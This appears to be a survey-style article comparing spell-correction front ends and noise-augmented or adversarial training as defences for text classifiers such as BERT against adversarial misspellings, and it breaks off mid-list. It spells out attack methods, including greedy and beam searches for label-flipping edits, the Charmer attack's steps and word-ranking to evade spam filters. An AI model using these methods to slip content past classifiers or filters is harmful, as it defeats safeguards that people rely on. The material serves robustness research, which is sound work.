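# Spell-correction and word-recognition front ends versus noise-augmented training of text models

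## Character edits and the two places to defend a text model

Spell-correction front ends and noise-augmented training are two ways to keep a text model accurate when its input contains misspellings, especially ones chosen to fool it. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns labels to text, such as marking an email as spam or a film review as favorable. Changing one or two letters can flip the label, even though a person can still read the text easily. A front end is a separate component that repairs or encodes the text before the classifier reads it. Noise-augmented training instead leaves the input unchanged and trains the classifier on misspelled examples.

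### What one changed letter does

In *Robust Encodings* (2020), Jones, Jia and colleagues turn the review "the movie was miserable" into "thae mvie wis misreable". Each word has one of the four kinds of character edit: an inserted character in "thae", a deleted one in "mvie", a replaced one in "wis" and two swapped neighbors in "misreable". A reader can still tell that the review is negative, but the input the classifier receives depends on how it splits text into units.

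A word-level model looks each word up in a fixed vocabulary and replaces every string outside it with the same placeholder, UNK ("unknown"). Here it will probably receive four UNKs and lose the one word that carried the opinion. A character-level model reads letter by letter, so it still gets every letter of "miserable", in a slightly different order. Subword models such as BERT, the pretrained language model behind most of the experiments on this subject, have a vocabulary of common words and word fragments, and they assemble any other string out of fragments. Swapping one pair of letters can therefore replace a familiar piece with several that have little to do with it. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reports a test by Benamar and colleagues, who took 100 misspelled words from each of three French corpora and compared the tokens that two French versions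 of BERT produced for the wrong and the right spelling. The average cosine similarity was 39% for medical text, 27% for emails and 19% for legal text.

One might still expect letters and fragments to help, since they preserve part of the damaged word. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found the opposite. They attacked four sentiment classifiers on short movie reviews with two labels, positive and negative, so that guessing would score about 50%. The accuracies, in percent, were:

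| What the model reads | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

BERT starts eleven points ahead of the word-level model but falls well behind it after a single edit per review. Pruthi and colleagues argue that this is because an attacker can only turn a word in the word-level model's input into UNK or, occasionally, into another vocabulary word. That model receives the same input for every misspelling of "miserable". For a character or subword model, nearly every misspelling is a different input, and the attacker needs only one that works.

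### The attacker's rules and how the search works

The number of possible inputs depends on which edits are allowed. Jones and colleagues allow one edit in every word, using only lowercase letters and keeping the first and last letters fixed. This rules out "Th movie as miserable", which drops the last letter of "The" and the first letter of "was". They count a swap of neighboring letters as one edit, although standard edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another, would count it as two. A word with *n* inner letters, and no two neighboring letters alike, then has 25*n* + 26 distinct insertions, 25*n* replacements, *n* deletions and *n* − 1 swaps. Including the unedited word, that makes 26(2*n* + 1) spellings. "The movie was miserable" therefore has 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 allowed versions.

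The attacker in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments is much weaker. It makes one or two edits per sentence, again only to inner letters, and cannot change very common words or words of fewer than four letters. It can insert a letter, drop one, swap two neighbors, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. There are 201 ways to insert a letter into "miserable" and only six ways to swap two, which suggests that insertions should hurt most and swaps least. The results follow that order, with BERT at 64.1% after a single swap, 59.2% after a drop, 54.3% after a keyboard slip and 46.2% after an insertion.

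All such rules are meant to keep the text understandable to readers. The ban on changing outer letters goes back to psycholinguistic work on how people read words with jumbled insides. Pruthi and colleagues also tested understanding directly. People still saw the original sentiment in 48 of 50 reviews that an attack had caused the model to misclassify, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. This small test covered only sparse edits, so it is less certain that people would understand a text with an edit in every word. Heavier attacks make this more doubtful. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, change up to half the letters of a chosen word, and at 30% their replacement attack turns "localhost" into "lswalhomt", which few people would recognize.

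Most of these attacks are black-box attacks, which don't need access to the model's internals. The attacker submits text, sees the label or a score, and tries again. Queries take time and may attract notice, so the attacker wants to know which words are worth editing. One method replaces each word in turn with an unknown token and records how much the score changes. This took Hotoğlu and colleagues hours on a whole corpus. Their faster method, which submits each word to the spam filter once, on its own, and records its score, took under a minute and was more effective. Inserting letters into the chosen words, at 30% of each word's length, reduced accuracy on a collection of Enron emails from 98.56% to 64.43% for a recurrent network and from 98.90% to 77.11% for a convolutional network. The filter used to score the words was also a recurrent network, which probably explains some of the difference.

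Nobody can try 431 million versions of every sentence, so attackers search. A greedy search on the running example, under the one-edit-per-word rule, would go like this:

1. Submit all 724 versions that contain exactly one edit. If any of them flips the label, stop.
2. Otherwise keep the version that most lowered the model's confidence in the correct label. Suppose its edit is in "miserable".
3. Submit all 335 versions that add an edit to one of the other three words, and continue in the same way if more edits are allowed.

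Greedy search has taken at most 1,059 queries to make two edits, while trying every pair would take 164,118. But it can miss a pair of edits that do little separately and flip the label together. Beam search lowers that risk by carrying several candidates forward. Jones and colleagues edit one word at a time and keep the five most damaging sentences at each step. To save time, they try only a handful of spellings per word, and only deletions for long words, so they try 7 of the 390 versions of "miserable". Even so, with every word open to edits, this search lowered BERT's average accuracy over six language-understanding tasks from 86.2% to 6.6%.

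### Four ways to count errors

Papers in this area report several similar-looking numbers. Here *f* is the classifier, *x* is an input with correct label *y*, *B*(*x*) is the set of all allowed versions of *x*, including *x* itself, and *a*(*x*) is the version that a particular attack finds. **1**[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 is the average over test examples.

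$$\text{clean accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

$$\text{attack accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbf{1}[f(a(x))=y]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\;\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

The minimum in the last formula means that an example counts only if the model is right on every allowed version. Defenders care about robust accuracy, but for most models nobody can compute it. Attack accuracy is always equal or higher, because the search can miss a version that the model gets wrong.

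A weak attack can make a defense look more robust than it is. If a search tries a thousand versions of a sentence and the defended model survives them all, the example counts as a success, even if some of the other 431 million versions would have fooled the model. Jones and colleagues could measure the gap for one of their own systems, a front end that gives a word and most of its typos the same code. Its accuracy was 73.4% under their beam search and 71.3% under the exhaustive check. The gap is small because that front end reduces almost all versions of a sentence to a few, so the search had little to miss. An ordinary subword model has no such protection. Some training methods instead give a provable lower bound on accuracy under attack, called certified accuracy, but the bounds become useless for networks as large as BERT.

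The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\,[\,f(a(x))\neq y \mid f(x)=y\,]$$

When the count runs over correctly classified inputs only, as in this formula, and the attacker leaves the model's existing mistakes alone, the conversion is simple:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{ASR})$$

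BERT's fall from 90.3% to 45.8% is an attack success rate (ASR) of 49.3%, since 0.903 × (1 − 0.493) ≈ 0.458. This product is the accuracy under one attack, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The bound is tight for the one-edit rule because Pruthi and colleagues tried every single edit, but their two-edit figures come from greedy search and are only upper bounds. Dividing by all inputs, including those the model already misclassified, gives a different ASR for the same experiment. An ASR is also hard to interpret without clean accuracy, since a classifier that answers "negative" to everything has an ASR of zero.

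### Repair the text or retrain the model

The first design puts a word recognizer *W* in front of a classifier *C*, so the whole system computes *C*(*W*(*x*)). When it works, *W* turns "thae mvie wis misreable" into "the movie was miserable" before passing it to *C*. Pruthi and colleagues train the two parts separately, so one recognizer can serve many tasks. It can also learn from any large body of text, because automatically misspelling clean sentences produces both the inputs and the correct outputs for training. However, *C* depends on *W*'s output. If *W* replaces "misreable" with the wrong word, *C* receives a correctly spelled sentence with no trace of the original spelling.

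Noise training keeps a single model *f*(*x*) and changes its training data. Data augmentation adds randomly misspelled copies of the training examples. Adversarial training adds misspellings chosen because they fool the current model, and repeats the search as the model improves. There is no intermediate step that can discard information, but every new task needs its own robust training. Subword tokenization also makes noise training harder. The strongest form of adversarial training in image recognition follows the model's gradients to the worst small change of the input. Jones and colleagues point out that this does not carry over to BERT, because different misspellings of a word break into different numbers of pieces.

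The choice between repairing noisy text and adapting the model to it is older than BERT. Spammers were already writing "v1@gra" and "mort gage" when Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, argued for repair. They granted that a filter that keeps learning will discover that "mort" and "gage" are bad signs, but a word has practically unlimited disguises and no filter will see them all in a reasonable time. Their model, which infers the intended letters from the visible ones, restored 796 of 849 disguised words in real spam. Sharma and Lewis, in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, likewise complained that a learned filter needs constant updates and lags behind the spammers. Sørensen and Larsen (2008), in *WordAdjust*, put a deobfuscation "frontend" before the spam filter SpamAssassin. Social media then raised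 the same choice for text that nobody had disguised. Eisenstein (2013), in *What to do about bad language on the internet*, described one camp that normalizes the text to suit the tools and another that adapts the tools to suit the text. He criticized both. Normalization has no agreed norm to aim at (is "flvr" *flavor* or *flavour*?), and it changes meanings when it turns "bro" into "brother". Adaptation treats Twitter as one kind of language when it holds many. Yang and Eisenstein (2013) nevertheless list gains from normalization in part-of-speech tagging, parsing and machine translation. Sperduti and Moreo's survey describes the two approaches as "double-step" methods and data augmentation, which some researchers regard as opposites.

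Attackers raise a problem that the debate over Twitter did not, because they respond to the defense. A misspelling that fooled the bare classifier may be harmless once *W* corrects it, so accuracy on such misspellings is weak evidence of how well *W* resists attack. The relevant test is an adaptive attack, which searches for edits that fool the whole of *C*(*W*(*x*)) or the retrained *f*. The main dispute is over which design holds up better under that test.

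Accuracy on clean text also matters, since most of the text a deployed classifier processes comes from people who are not attacking it. A recognizer can change a surname or slang term that was already correct, and a model trained on thousands of misspellings may become less accurate on ordinary text.

The remaining concern applies only to the front end, which is itself a model that an attacker can study. It passes its mistakes on to the classifier, and an attacker can predict how it will handle words it does not know. Its sensitivity, roughly the number of different outputs an attacker can get from it by varying the spelling, determines how many chances the attacker has to fool the classifier.

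## Training the model on misspelled text

How well noise training works depends on which misspellings go into the training data, and when.

### Random copies

In data augmentation, the model trains on the original texts together with misspelled copies, using the usual loss. Each copy keeps the label of its original, on the assumption that a reader would still understand it the same way. Pruthi and colleagues added one copy per training example, each with a single edit, and Jones and colleagues added four randomly misspelled copies per example. Both groups found that BERT trained this way was less robust to misspellings than BERT behind their own front ends.

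Neither recipe covers more than a tiny fraction of the misspellings an attacker may use. Under their rule of one edit per word, Jones and colleagues count an average of about 10⁹⁷ allowed versions per review in SST-2, a standard collection of short film reviews. The longest reviews dominate this average because each extra word multiplies the count. Ten words the size of "movie" still have about 4 × 10²² versions, and augmentation trains the model on four of them.

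A model can handle misspellings it never trained on, since it can learn in general that odd fragments carry little meaning. But randomly misspelled copies of the training text do not target the model's weak spots. Suppose an attacker may use any of a set of misspelled versions of a text, and one in a hundred of them fools the model. Four random copies will miss all of those versions 96% of the time, while an attacker who tries a thousand random versions will almost certainly find one. Augmentation lowers the average error over the allowed versions, but robust accuracy depends on the worst of them.

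### Fresh noise for a model that reads letters

Random noise can do better than this if the model reads letters and the noise keeps changing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Character-Level Word Embedding and Adversarial Stability Training to Defend Adversarial Text*, replaced the usual table of word vectors with a small network that builds each word's vector from its letters, so that no string falls outside the vocabulary. A recurrent network then classifies the sequence of vectors. In every pass over the training data, each word of each sentence receives one new random edit (a swap, substitution, deletion or insertion), and training minimizes three losses together:

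$$L = L_{\text{true}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{noisy}} + \beta\,L_{\text{diff}}$$

*L*<sub>true</sub> is the ordinary classification loss on the clean sentence and *L*<sub>noisy</sub> is the same loss on the misspelled one. *L*<sub>diff</sub> is the mean squared difference between the vectors of each word and its misspelling, so minimizing it trains the letter-reading network to give "never" and "enver" nearly the same vector. Liu and colleagues call this stability training and set α and β to 1.

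They took the design apart on AG News, a set of news items with four topic labels. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Clean text | Gradient-ranked attack | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word vectors | 92.22 | 53.41 | 82.50 |
| Vectors built from letters | 91.96 | 70.99 | 87.88 |
| … with *L*<sub>diff</sub> | 91.70 | 76.04 | 88.25 |
| … with *L*<sub>noisy</sub> | 91.88 | 84.44 | 89.39 |
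| … with both | 92.24 | 84.34 | 89.45 |

Giving the model letters as input recovers more than 17 points under attack, and training it on the noisy copies recovers another 13. The stability term helps when it is the only addition, but has no measurable further effect when the model also trains on the noisy copies. Most of the training gain therefore comes from data augmentation with new edits in every pass.

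The attack in the middle column is weaker than its use of gradients suggests. It ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each word, then edits each word once in that order until the total edit distance reaches 30. The edits are random, and the attacker never checks whether they helped. Film reviews average 19 words in this experiment, so a budget of 30 is usually enough to edit every word. The ranking therefore hardly matters, and the test noise is almost the same as the training noise. A typical AG News item has 47 words, so the budget runs out about halfway through.

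Liu and colleagues' main claim is that their best model "can defend 93.19%" of the gradient-based examples. That figure is 100% minus the average relative drop in accuracy, 6.81%, a measure that favors models with low accuracy on clean text. On the film reviews, their model's accuracy fell from 74.85% to 67.22%. An ordinary word-level classifier, run on text first corrected by After the Deadline, an off-the-shelf spell checker that uses context, fell from 80.45% to 67.55%, so it was better on clean text and no worse under attack. Over all five datasets, the two systems stayed within two points of each other under this attack.

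The trained model and the spell checker differ more clearly on human misspellings. Liu and colleagues built a table of 38,373 misspellings of 7,392 words from published error lists, and replaced every word that appeared in the table with one of its misspellings. The trained model beat the spell checker on all five datasets, by 4 to 9 points. It had trained only on random edits, so in this case robustness to random noise carried over to errors that people make.

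### Copies that fool the current model

Adversarial training starts with a classifier trained on clean text, then alternates between attacking it and training further on the misspellings that succeed, with their correct labels. The ideal that this approximates is a minimum over a maximum, where θ stands for the model's weights, *L* for the classification loss and *B*(*x*) for the allowed versions of *x*:

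$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\ \max_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),y\big)$$

For images, approximating the inner maximum takes little computation. The gradient shows how the loss changes with each pixel, so the attacker nudges all the pixels in the direction that increases the loss, clips the result to the allowed range, and repeats this a few times. Each step produces a valid image. The same method doesn't work directly on text, because a small step away from the vector for "miserable" lands on a point that belongs to no word. Jones and colleagues pointed out that subword splitting adds another obstacle. If BERT's tokenizer keeps "miserable" as one piece but splits "misreable" into three, the gradient at the original vector has no entries for the two extra pieces, and every later word moves two places along.

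In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) used gradients to search for harmful misspellings. They took many candidate misspellings of a sentence, padded their vector sequences to a common length, and fed BERT a weighted blend of them. Because the weights are continuous, gradient steps can raise the weights of the more harmful candidates, and the attack outputs the candidate with the largest final weight. The method is fast, but the blend is not a sentence, and the candidate with the largest weight isn't always the most harmful. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the gradient method fooled BERT on 72.64% of the inputs, against 97.01% for a plain search. On SST-2 it nearly matched the search's success rate (97.52% against 100%) but needed 2.68 edits on average instead of 1.47.

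The plain search is Charmer, the attack that the paper introduces. For one edit, it works like this:

1. Treat every character, every gap between characters and both ends of the sentence as a position, which gives 2*m* + 1 positions for *m* characters.
2. Put a space at each position in turn (or delete the space already there) and record the loss.
3. Keep the 20 positions where the loss was highest.
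4. At each of these, try every character in the alphabet, as well as deletion, and keep the sentence with the highest loss.

The average SST-2 sentence has about 214 positions, and the alphabet has 55 characters, so one attack takes roughly 214 + 20 × 56 ≈ 1,330 model evaluations. Training must repeat the attack for each new adversarial copy of a sentence.

### Training BERT against Charmer

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues paid that price for BERT on SST-2. They trained with TRADES, an objective that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019 for image classifiers. Writing *p*(*x*) for the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels, it is:

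$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are equal. The first term rewards correct answers on clean text. The second penalizes the model for changing its answer between the clean sentence and its worst allowed version, and doesn't use the correct label. The constant β, which is unrelated to the β in stability training, sets the trade-off between accuracy on clean text and consistency.

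In this experiment, Charmer generated the worst version of each training text, using at most one edit. The comparison used the same setup with TextGrad, an attack that replaces whole tokens. Each training run lasted one epoch (a single pass over the data), and the results are averages over five random starts. The test attacks were one-edit Charmer and TextFooler, which substitutes words. The last column below gives accuracy under attack, converted from ASR. All figures are percentages.

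| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR, one character edit | ASR, word substitution | Accuracy under one character edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43 | 64.02 | 95.16 | 33.3 |
| Charmer | 87.20 ± 1.34 | 20.34 ± 1.17 | 95.17 ± 1.15 | 69.5 |
| TextGrad | 80.94 ± 0.60 | 67.34 ± 4.87 | 71.36 ± 3.63 | 26.4 |

Training against Charmer cut the attack's success rate by more than two thirds and doubled accuracy under attack, but it did not improve robustness to word substitutions. Training on TextGrad's token replacements gave some protection against word substitutions and none against character edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that TextGrad training harms robustness to character edits, but the rise in attack success rate from 64.02% to 67.34% is smaller than the variation between runs, so the data support only the conclusion that it does not help.

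The 5.2-point loss of clean accuracy may not all be due to the defense. The standard row has no spread, and its 92.43% is exactly the clean accuracy of the ready-made BERT model that the paper attacks in its other experiments. The baseline was therefore probably that downloaded model, with its own training schedule, and not a model trained for one epoch like the others. The training curves also suggest that training for longer than one epoch might help with Charmer, since clean accuracy and accuracy under character attack were both still rising at the end. With TextGrad, both rose for about 400 steps and then declined.

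The test was narrow in two other ways. It allowed only one edit, although fooling an undefended BERT already takes 1.47 on average, and the paper gives no result for the trained model at two or three edits. It also used Charmer for both training and testing, which would hide any weakness that Charmer tends to overlook. Later results from much smaller networks that read single characters give some reassurance on the second point. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) compared Charmer with a check of every possible edit, and the two accuracies never differed by more than 0.17 points at one edit. If the same holds for BERT, 69.5% is close to the true robust accuracy for a single edit.

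### Why the later attempt gained more

Pruthi and colleagues also tried adversarial training in 2019, and it too did worse than their word recognizer. The 2024 result looks very different, but nobody has run the old and new training recipes side by side, so the explanation that follows is mostly interpretation.

Charmer's single edit succeeds against an undefended BERT 64% of the time, while the exhaustive one-edit attack of Pruthi and colleagues, which could change only inner letters, succeeded 49% of the time. The result is therefore not due to Charmer being an easier test.

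Timing is a plausible cause. With TRADES, the attack is part of the loss, so every adversarial sentence targets roughly the current model. Copies added to the training set in advance become less useful because the model soon learns them and its remaining weaknesses are elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also drew new noise in every epoch, and their model gained a lot from it. But neither paper includes a second model trained on a fixed set of copies, which would isolate the effect.

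The match between training and testing has better support. The TextGrad and Charmer rows of the table show that robustness to one kind of attack does not carry over to the other. There are also reasons to doubt that it carries over between kinds of character edit. Charmer's most frequent edits against undefended models insert punctuation marks and symbols, so a model trained on such edits may have learned mainly to ignore stray punctuation. A swap of two letters has an edit distance of two, so training and testing at distance one include no swaps such as "misreable". A fair test would attack the trained model with swaps and with several edits per sentence.

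The TRADES objective may also account for some of the improvement. Nobody has trained BERT on Charmer's misspellings with the ordinary loss, so how much TRADES contributes is unknown.

These questions are still open partly because the experiments are expensive. Sperduti and Moreo find that research on misspellings has declined since large language models arrived and has produced few new defenses, probably because those models are expensive to experiment on. Adversarial training against character edits is among the more computationally demanding options, since it takes more than a thousand evaluations per adversarial sentence.

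### Training with a guarantee

Certified training aims for a proof, a calculation showing that no allowed edit changes the model's answer on a given input.

The older technique, interval bound propagation, sends a box through the network instead of a single input. The box gives a lower and an upper limit for every number. Suppose the score for the correct label minus the score for the other label is 2*a* − 3*b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.2. The smallest possible difference is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, which is above zero, so the correct label scores higher for every input in the box. The same arithmetic works layer by layer, and training can minimize the loss at the worst point of the final box.

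Boxes that bound a model's possible inputs work badly for text. If an attacker may replace any one character, the box at each position must hold the vectors of all characters. Together these boxes contain every sentence of the same length, including both "the movie was wonderful" and "the movie was miserable", so no useful classifier can give everything in them the same label. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe it, a method that Po-Sen Huang and colleagues published in 2019 avoids this by drawing the box later. It runs every version with one replaced character through the first layers of a convolutional network and draws the box around the results after the pooling layer, which condenses a text of any length into one vector. It then enlarges the box to cover more replacements. This was feasible because Huang and colleagues allowed only replacements by neighboring keys, which gives at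 most 206 versions of an SST-2 sentence and 722 of an AG News item. With insertions, deletions and replacements by any character, the maximum rises to 33,742 and 85,686. Enlarging the box also stops working once insertions and deletions are allowed.

LipsLev, the method that Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher propose, drops the box and bounds how much a single edit can matter. Let *g*(*P*) be the margin for text *P*, the score of the correct label *y* minus the score of a rival label *ŷ*. If one edit can never change the margin by more than a constant *G*, then a margin of *g* survives any ⌊*g*/*G*⌋ edits. With *G* = 1 and a margin of 2.4, no two edits can flip the answer. For a network with one convolutional layer, the constant is a product of three factors:

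$$|g(P)-g(Q)|\ \le\ \lVert w_y-w_{\hat{y}}\rVert_r\cdot\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{q}\lVert K_i\rVert_p\Big)\cdot M(E)\cdot d(P,Q)$$

Here *d*(*P*, *Q*) is the edit distance between the two texts, and *p* and *r* specify two norms, which measure size, with 1/*p* + 1/*r* = 1. *M*(*E*) is the size of the largest character vector or difference between two character vectors, because inserting or deleting a character adds or removes one vector, and replacing a character changes one vector to another. The sum is over the convolution's *q* weight matrices *K<sub>i</sub>*. Each matrix counts once because the convolution's window of *q* characters slides along the text, so each matrix is applied once to a changed character. The remaining factor compares the output weights *w* of the two labels.

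Ordinary training makes the constant *G*, which bounds how much a single edit can change the margin, far too large to be useful. On SST-2, one network trained this way reached 87.2% clean accuracy, but its *G* was about 129 and the method could not certify any sentences. LipsLev therefore divides each layer by its own factor during training, which keeps the constant at 1 or less. In the same setting, clean accuracy dropped to 66.6%, and the method could certify 7.2% of the sentences. Penalizing a large *G* in the loss worked no better. A weak penalty left almost nothing certified, and a strong one pushed the network toward giving every sentence the same label.

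For each dataset, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained versions with three norms *p*. The table shows the version that certified the most at two edits. IMDB contains long film reviews, and Fake News contains news articles. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Exact robust accuracy, one edit | Certified by intervals, one edit | Certified by LipsLev, one edit | Certified by LipsLev, two edits |
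|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
| IMDB | 69.57 | 61.00 | 47.30 | 28.73 | 6.80 |
| Fake News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 75.33 |

The interval column uses a version of the 2019 method adapted to handle insertions and deletions. It may understate the older method because the networks were trained for LipsLev. Training them for interval bounds was impractical with so many versions. The Fake News row covers only 50 articles. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them. Certified AG News items averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the rest.

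For one edit, there is not much need for either certificate on networks this small. Trying every edit gives the exact figures and took about 29 seconds per AG News item, slightly less than the interval method. LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second. LipsLev's advantage starts at two edits, where trying every combination becomes infeasible, but its guarantees there are mostly weak. On AG News, Charmer's two-edit attack left 46.47% of the items correctly classified, and LipsLev could certify 13.93%, so the true robust accuracy is between the two.

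All these networks have a single convolutional layer and read single characters. On SST-2, they are about as accurate on clean text as Charmer-trained BERT is under a one-edit attack. Neither LipsLev nor the 2019 method covers transformers, the family of models that includes BERT. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles. A subword tokenizer groups characters before the model reads them, and nobody has a way to bound how much one edit can change the grouping. Transformers that read single characters, and so don't need a subword tokenizer, do poorly on classification tasks. Self-attention, the operation at the core of a transformer, has no finite constant *G*.

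## Word recognizers that read first, last and inner letters

A word recognizer also learns from misspelled text, but it trains on the correct spelling of every word instead of one label for the whole text. Pruthi and colleagues and Jones and colleagues both tested a recognizer with the design from *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016). The design is "semi-character" because it uses only a word's first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between.

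### The evidence from reading

The idea comes from research on how people read jumbled words. In a 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham University, Graham Rawlinson found that shuffling the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding of a text. In 2003 a passage beginning "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" spread online, claiming that only the first and last letters need to be in the right place. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, called this a hoax, since nobody at Cambridge had done such research. In their experiment, readers' eyes stopped an average of 10.4 times on a normal sentence, 11.4 times when the inner letters of words were jumbled, 12.6 times when the endings were, and 13.0 times when the beginnings were.

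According to a web page of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, jumbling the inner letters of words slows reading by 11%, and replacing letters slows it more. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* (Warrington, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in 20 young and 20 older adults. Both groups understood sentences with swapped neighboring letters normally, but swaps at the edges of words slowed them more than swaps inside. So people use the order of inner letters, though they depend on it less than on the outer letters, while the semi-character network discards their order completely.

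### Encoding "misreable" by hand

The network receives each word as three blocks of numbers, with one entry per character of the alphabet in each block. The first block has a 1 for the word's first letter and zeros elsewhere (a one-hot vector), the middle block counts the inner letters, and the last block is a one-hot vector for the last letter. For "University", the first block marks U, the middle block has a 2 for i and a 1 each for e, n, r, s, t and v, and the last block marks y. Sakaguchi and colleagues use 76 characters, so every word becomes 228 numbers, nearly all of them zero.

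| Spelling | First | Inner letters | Last | Entries that differ from "miserable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miserable | m | a, b, e, i, l, r, s | e | – |
| misreable (swap) | m | a, b, e, i, l, r, s | e | 0 |
| misrable (drop) | m | a, b, i, l, r, s | e | 1 |
| misserable (added letter) | m | a, b, e, i, l, r, s, s | e | 1 |
| miderable (keyboard slip) | m | a, b, d, e, i, l, r | e | 2 |

"Misreable" and "miserable" have the same code, as do all 5,040 orders of the seven inner letters, so in the same sentence the recognizer must return the same word for all of them, whatever its weights are. An added letter changes the code by raising one of the counts, but the code doesn't record where the letter went, so the 201 ways to add a letter to "miserable" produce only 26 codes. Drops and replacements in this word all produce different codes. The 390 spellings of "miserable" that Jones and colleagues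 allow shrink to 209 codes.

Ignoring the order of inner letters also gives some correctly spelled words the same code, such as "salt" and "slat". The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's page gives the example "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could mean that sherpas had pitons and plates or that seraphs had pintos and petals. Even when the words are spelled correctly, the semi-character network gives both sentences identical codes, so it cannot tell them apart as a person could.

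In most sentences the surrounding words settle such cases, so the network needs context. It feeds the codes, one word at a time, to an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a running memory along the sentence. At position *n* the LSTM produces a vector *h<sub>n</sub>*, and the probability that the intended word is *v* is

$$p_n(v)=\frac{\exp(w_v\cdot h_n)}{\sum_{u}\exp(w_u\cdot h_n)}$$

where *w<sub>v</sub>* is a learned vector for word *v* and the sum runs over a fixed vocabulary. The recognizer outputs the most probable word. In Sakaguchi and colleagues' version, the memory runs only from left to right. Pruthi and colleagues use a BiLSTM, which adds a second LSTM running from right to left, so that later words can also help. Either way, every string in the input yields exactly one word, so the recognizer can't rejoin "mort gage" or split "themovie".

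### What the original network could recognize

Sakaguchi and colleagues trained and tested their network on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, using a 10,000-word vocabulary. They applied one kind of noise at a time to every word of more than three letters, except words with digits. The network restored 98.96% of words with jumbled inner letters, compared with 57.15% for Enchant, a dictionary-based spell checker. It also restored 96.70% of words with an inserted letter (Enchant restored 88.54%) and 85.74% of words with a deleted letter (Enchant restored 37.01%).

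The 98.96% accuracy on jumbled words is less impressive than it looks, because jumbling doesn't change a word's code. The network receives the same input from jumbled text as from clean text, so it would be equally accurate on those words without any noise. The test therefore measured how well the codes distinguish 10,000 English words. A network with 50 hidden units, stored in a 2 MB file, was almost as accurate (98.48%) as the full network with 650. The errors were mostly lost capitals at the start of a sentence ("Once" became "once") and confusions between words that share a code, such as "there" and "three" or "form" and "from".

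Insertions and deletions are both difficult for a word recognizer, but deletions are harder because they remove information. For example, "place" without its l is "pace", and "mss" could come from "mess", "mass" or "miss".

Sakaguchi and colleagues also tried coarser codes on jumbled words. Accuracy fell to 98.68% when the last letter was counted together with the inner ones, to 98.12% when the first letter was, and to 96.79% when all letters were counted together. This matches the order of difficulty for human readers, which they take as a sign that the network imitates part of human word recognition. The match may only reflect English vocabulary, in which keeping the first letter separate leaves fewer words with identical codes than keeping the last letter separate. Counting all letters together is more useful for a defense, because it loses only about two points of accuracy and would make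 the recognizer ignore swaps anywhere in a word, including at its edges.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Multi-level Dependencies for Robust Word Recognition*, retrained the network on the same text and got 91.55% on deletions, almost six points above the original figure, so implementation details matter. They then let the noise affect any letter, including the first and last. Insertions were no harder than before, but accuracy on replaced letters fell from 87.09% to 81.12%. Their own recognizer, which also learns to spell out the corrected word letter by letter, reached 85.17% on the same replacements.

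Pruthi and colleagues object that the original test covered only words in the recognizer's vocabulary. A recognizer that could output only a few words might score 100% on such a test and fail on all other words. An attacker can choose to edit words outside a recognizer's vocabulary.

### Three backoffs for unknown words

Pruthi and colleagues trained their recognizer on the 8,544 film reviews of SST, after giving each word a random swap, drop, added letter or keyboard slip. They capped its vocabulary at 10,000 words, although the reviews contain more than 16,000, and used UNK as the training target for the rest. Random edits may not be the best training material, since Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020), in *NeuSpell*, later found that correctors trained on realistic misspellings in context corrected 9 percentage points more errors than correctors trained on random ones.

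When the recognizer outputs UNK, the system still has to send something to the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues compared three of these backoffs:

- Pass-through sends the word exactly as the user typed it, including any misspelling.
- Neutral backoff sends the word "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
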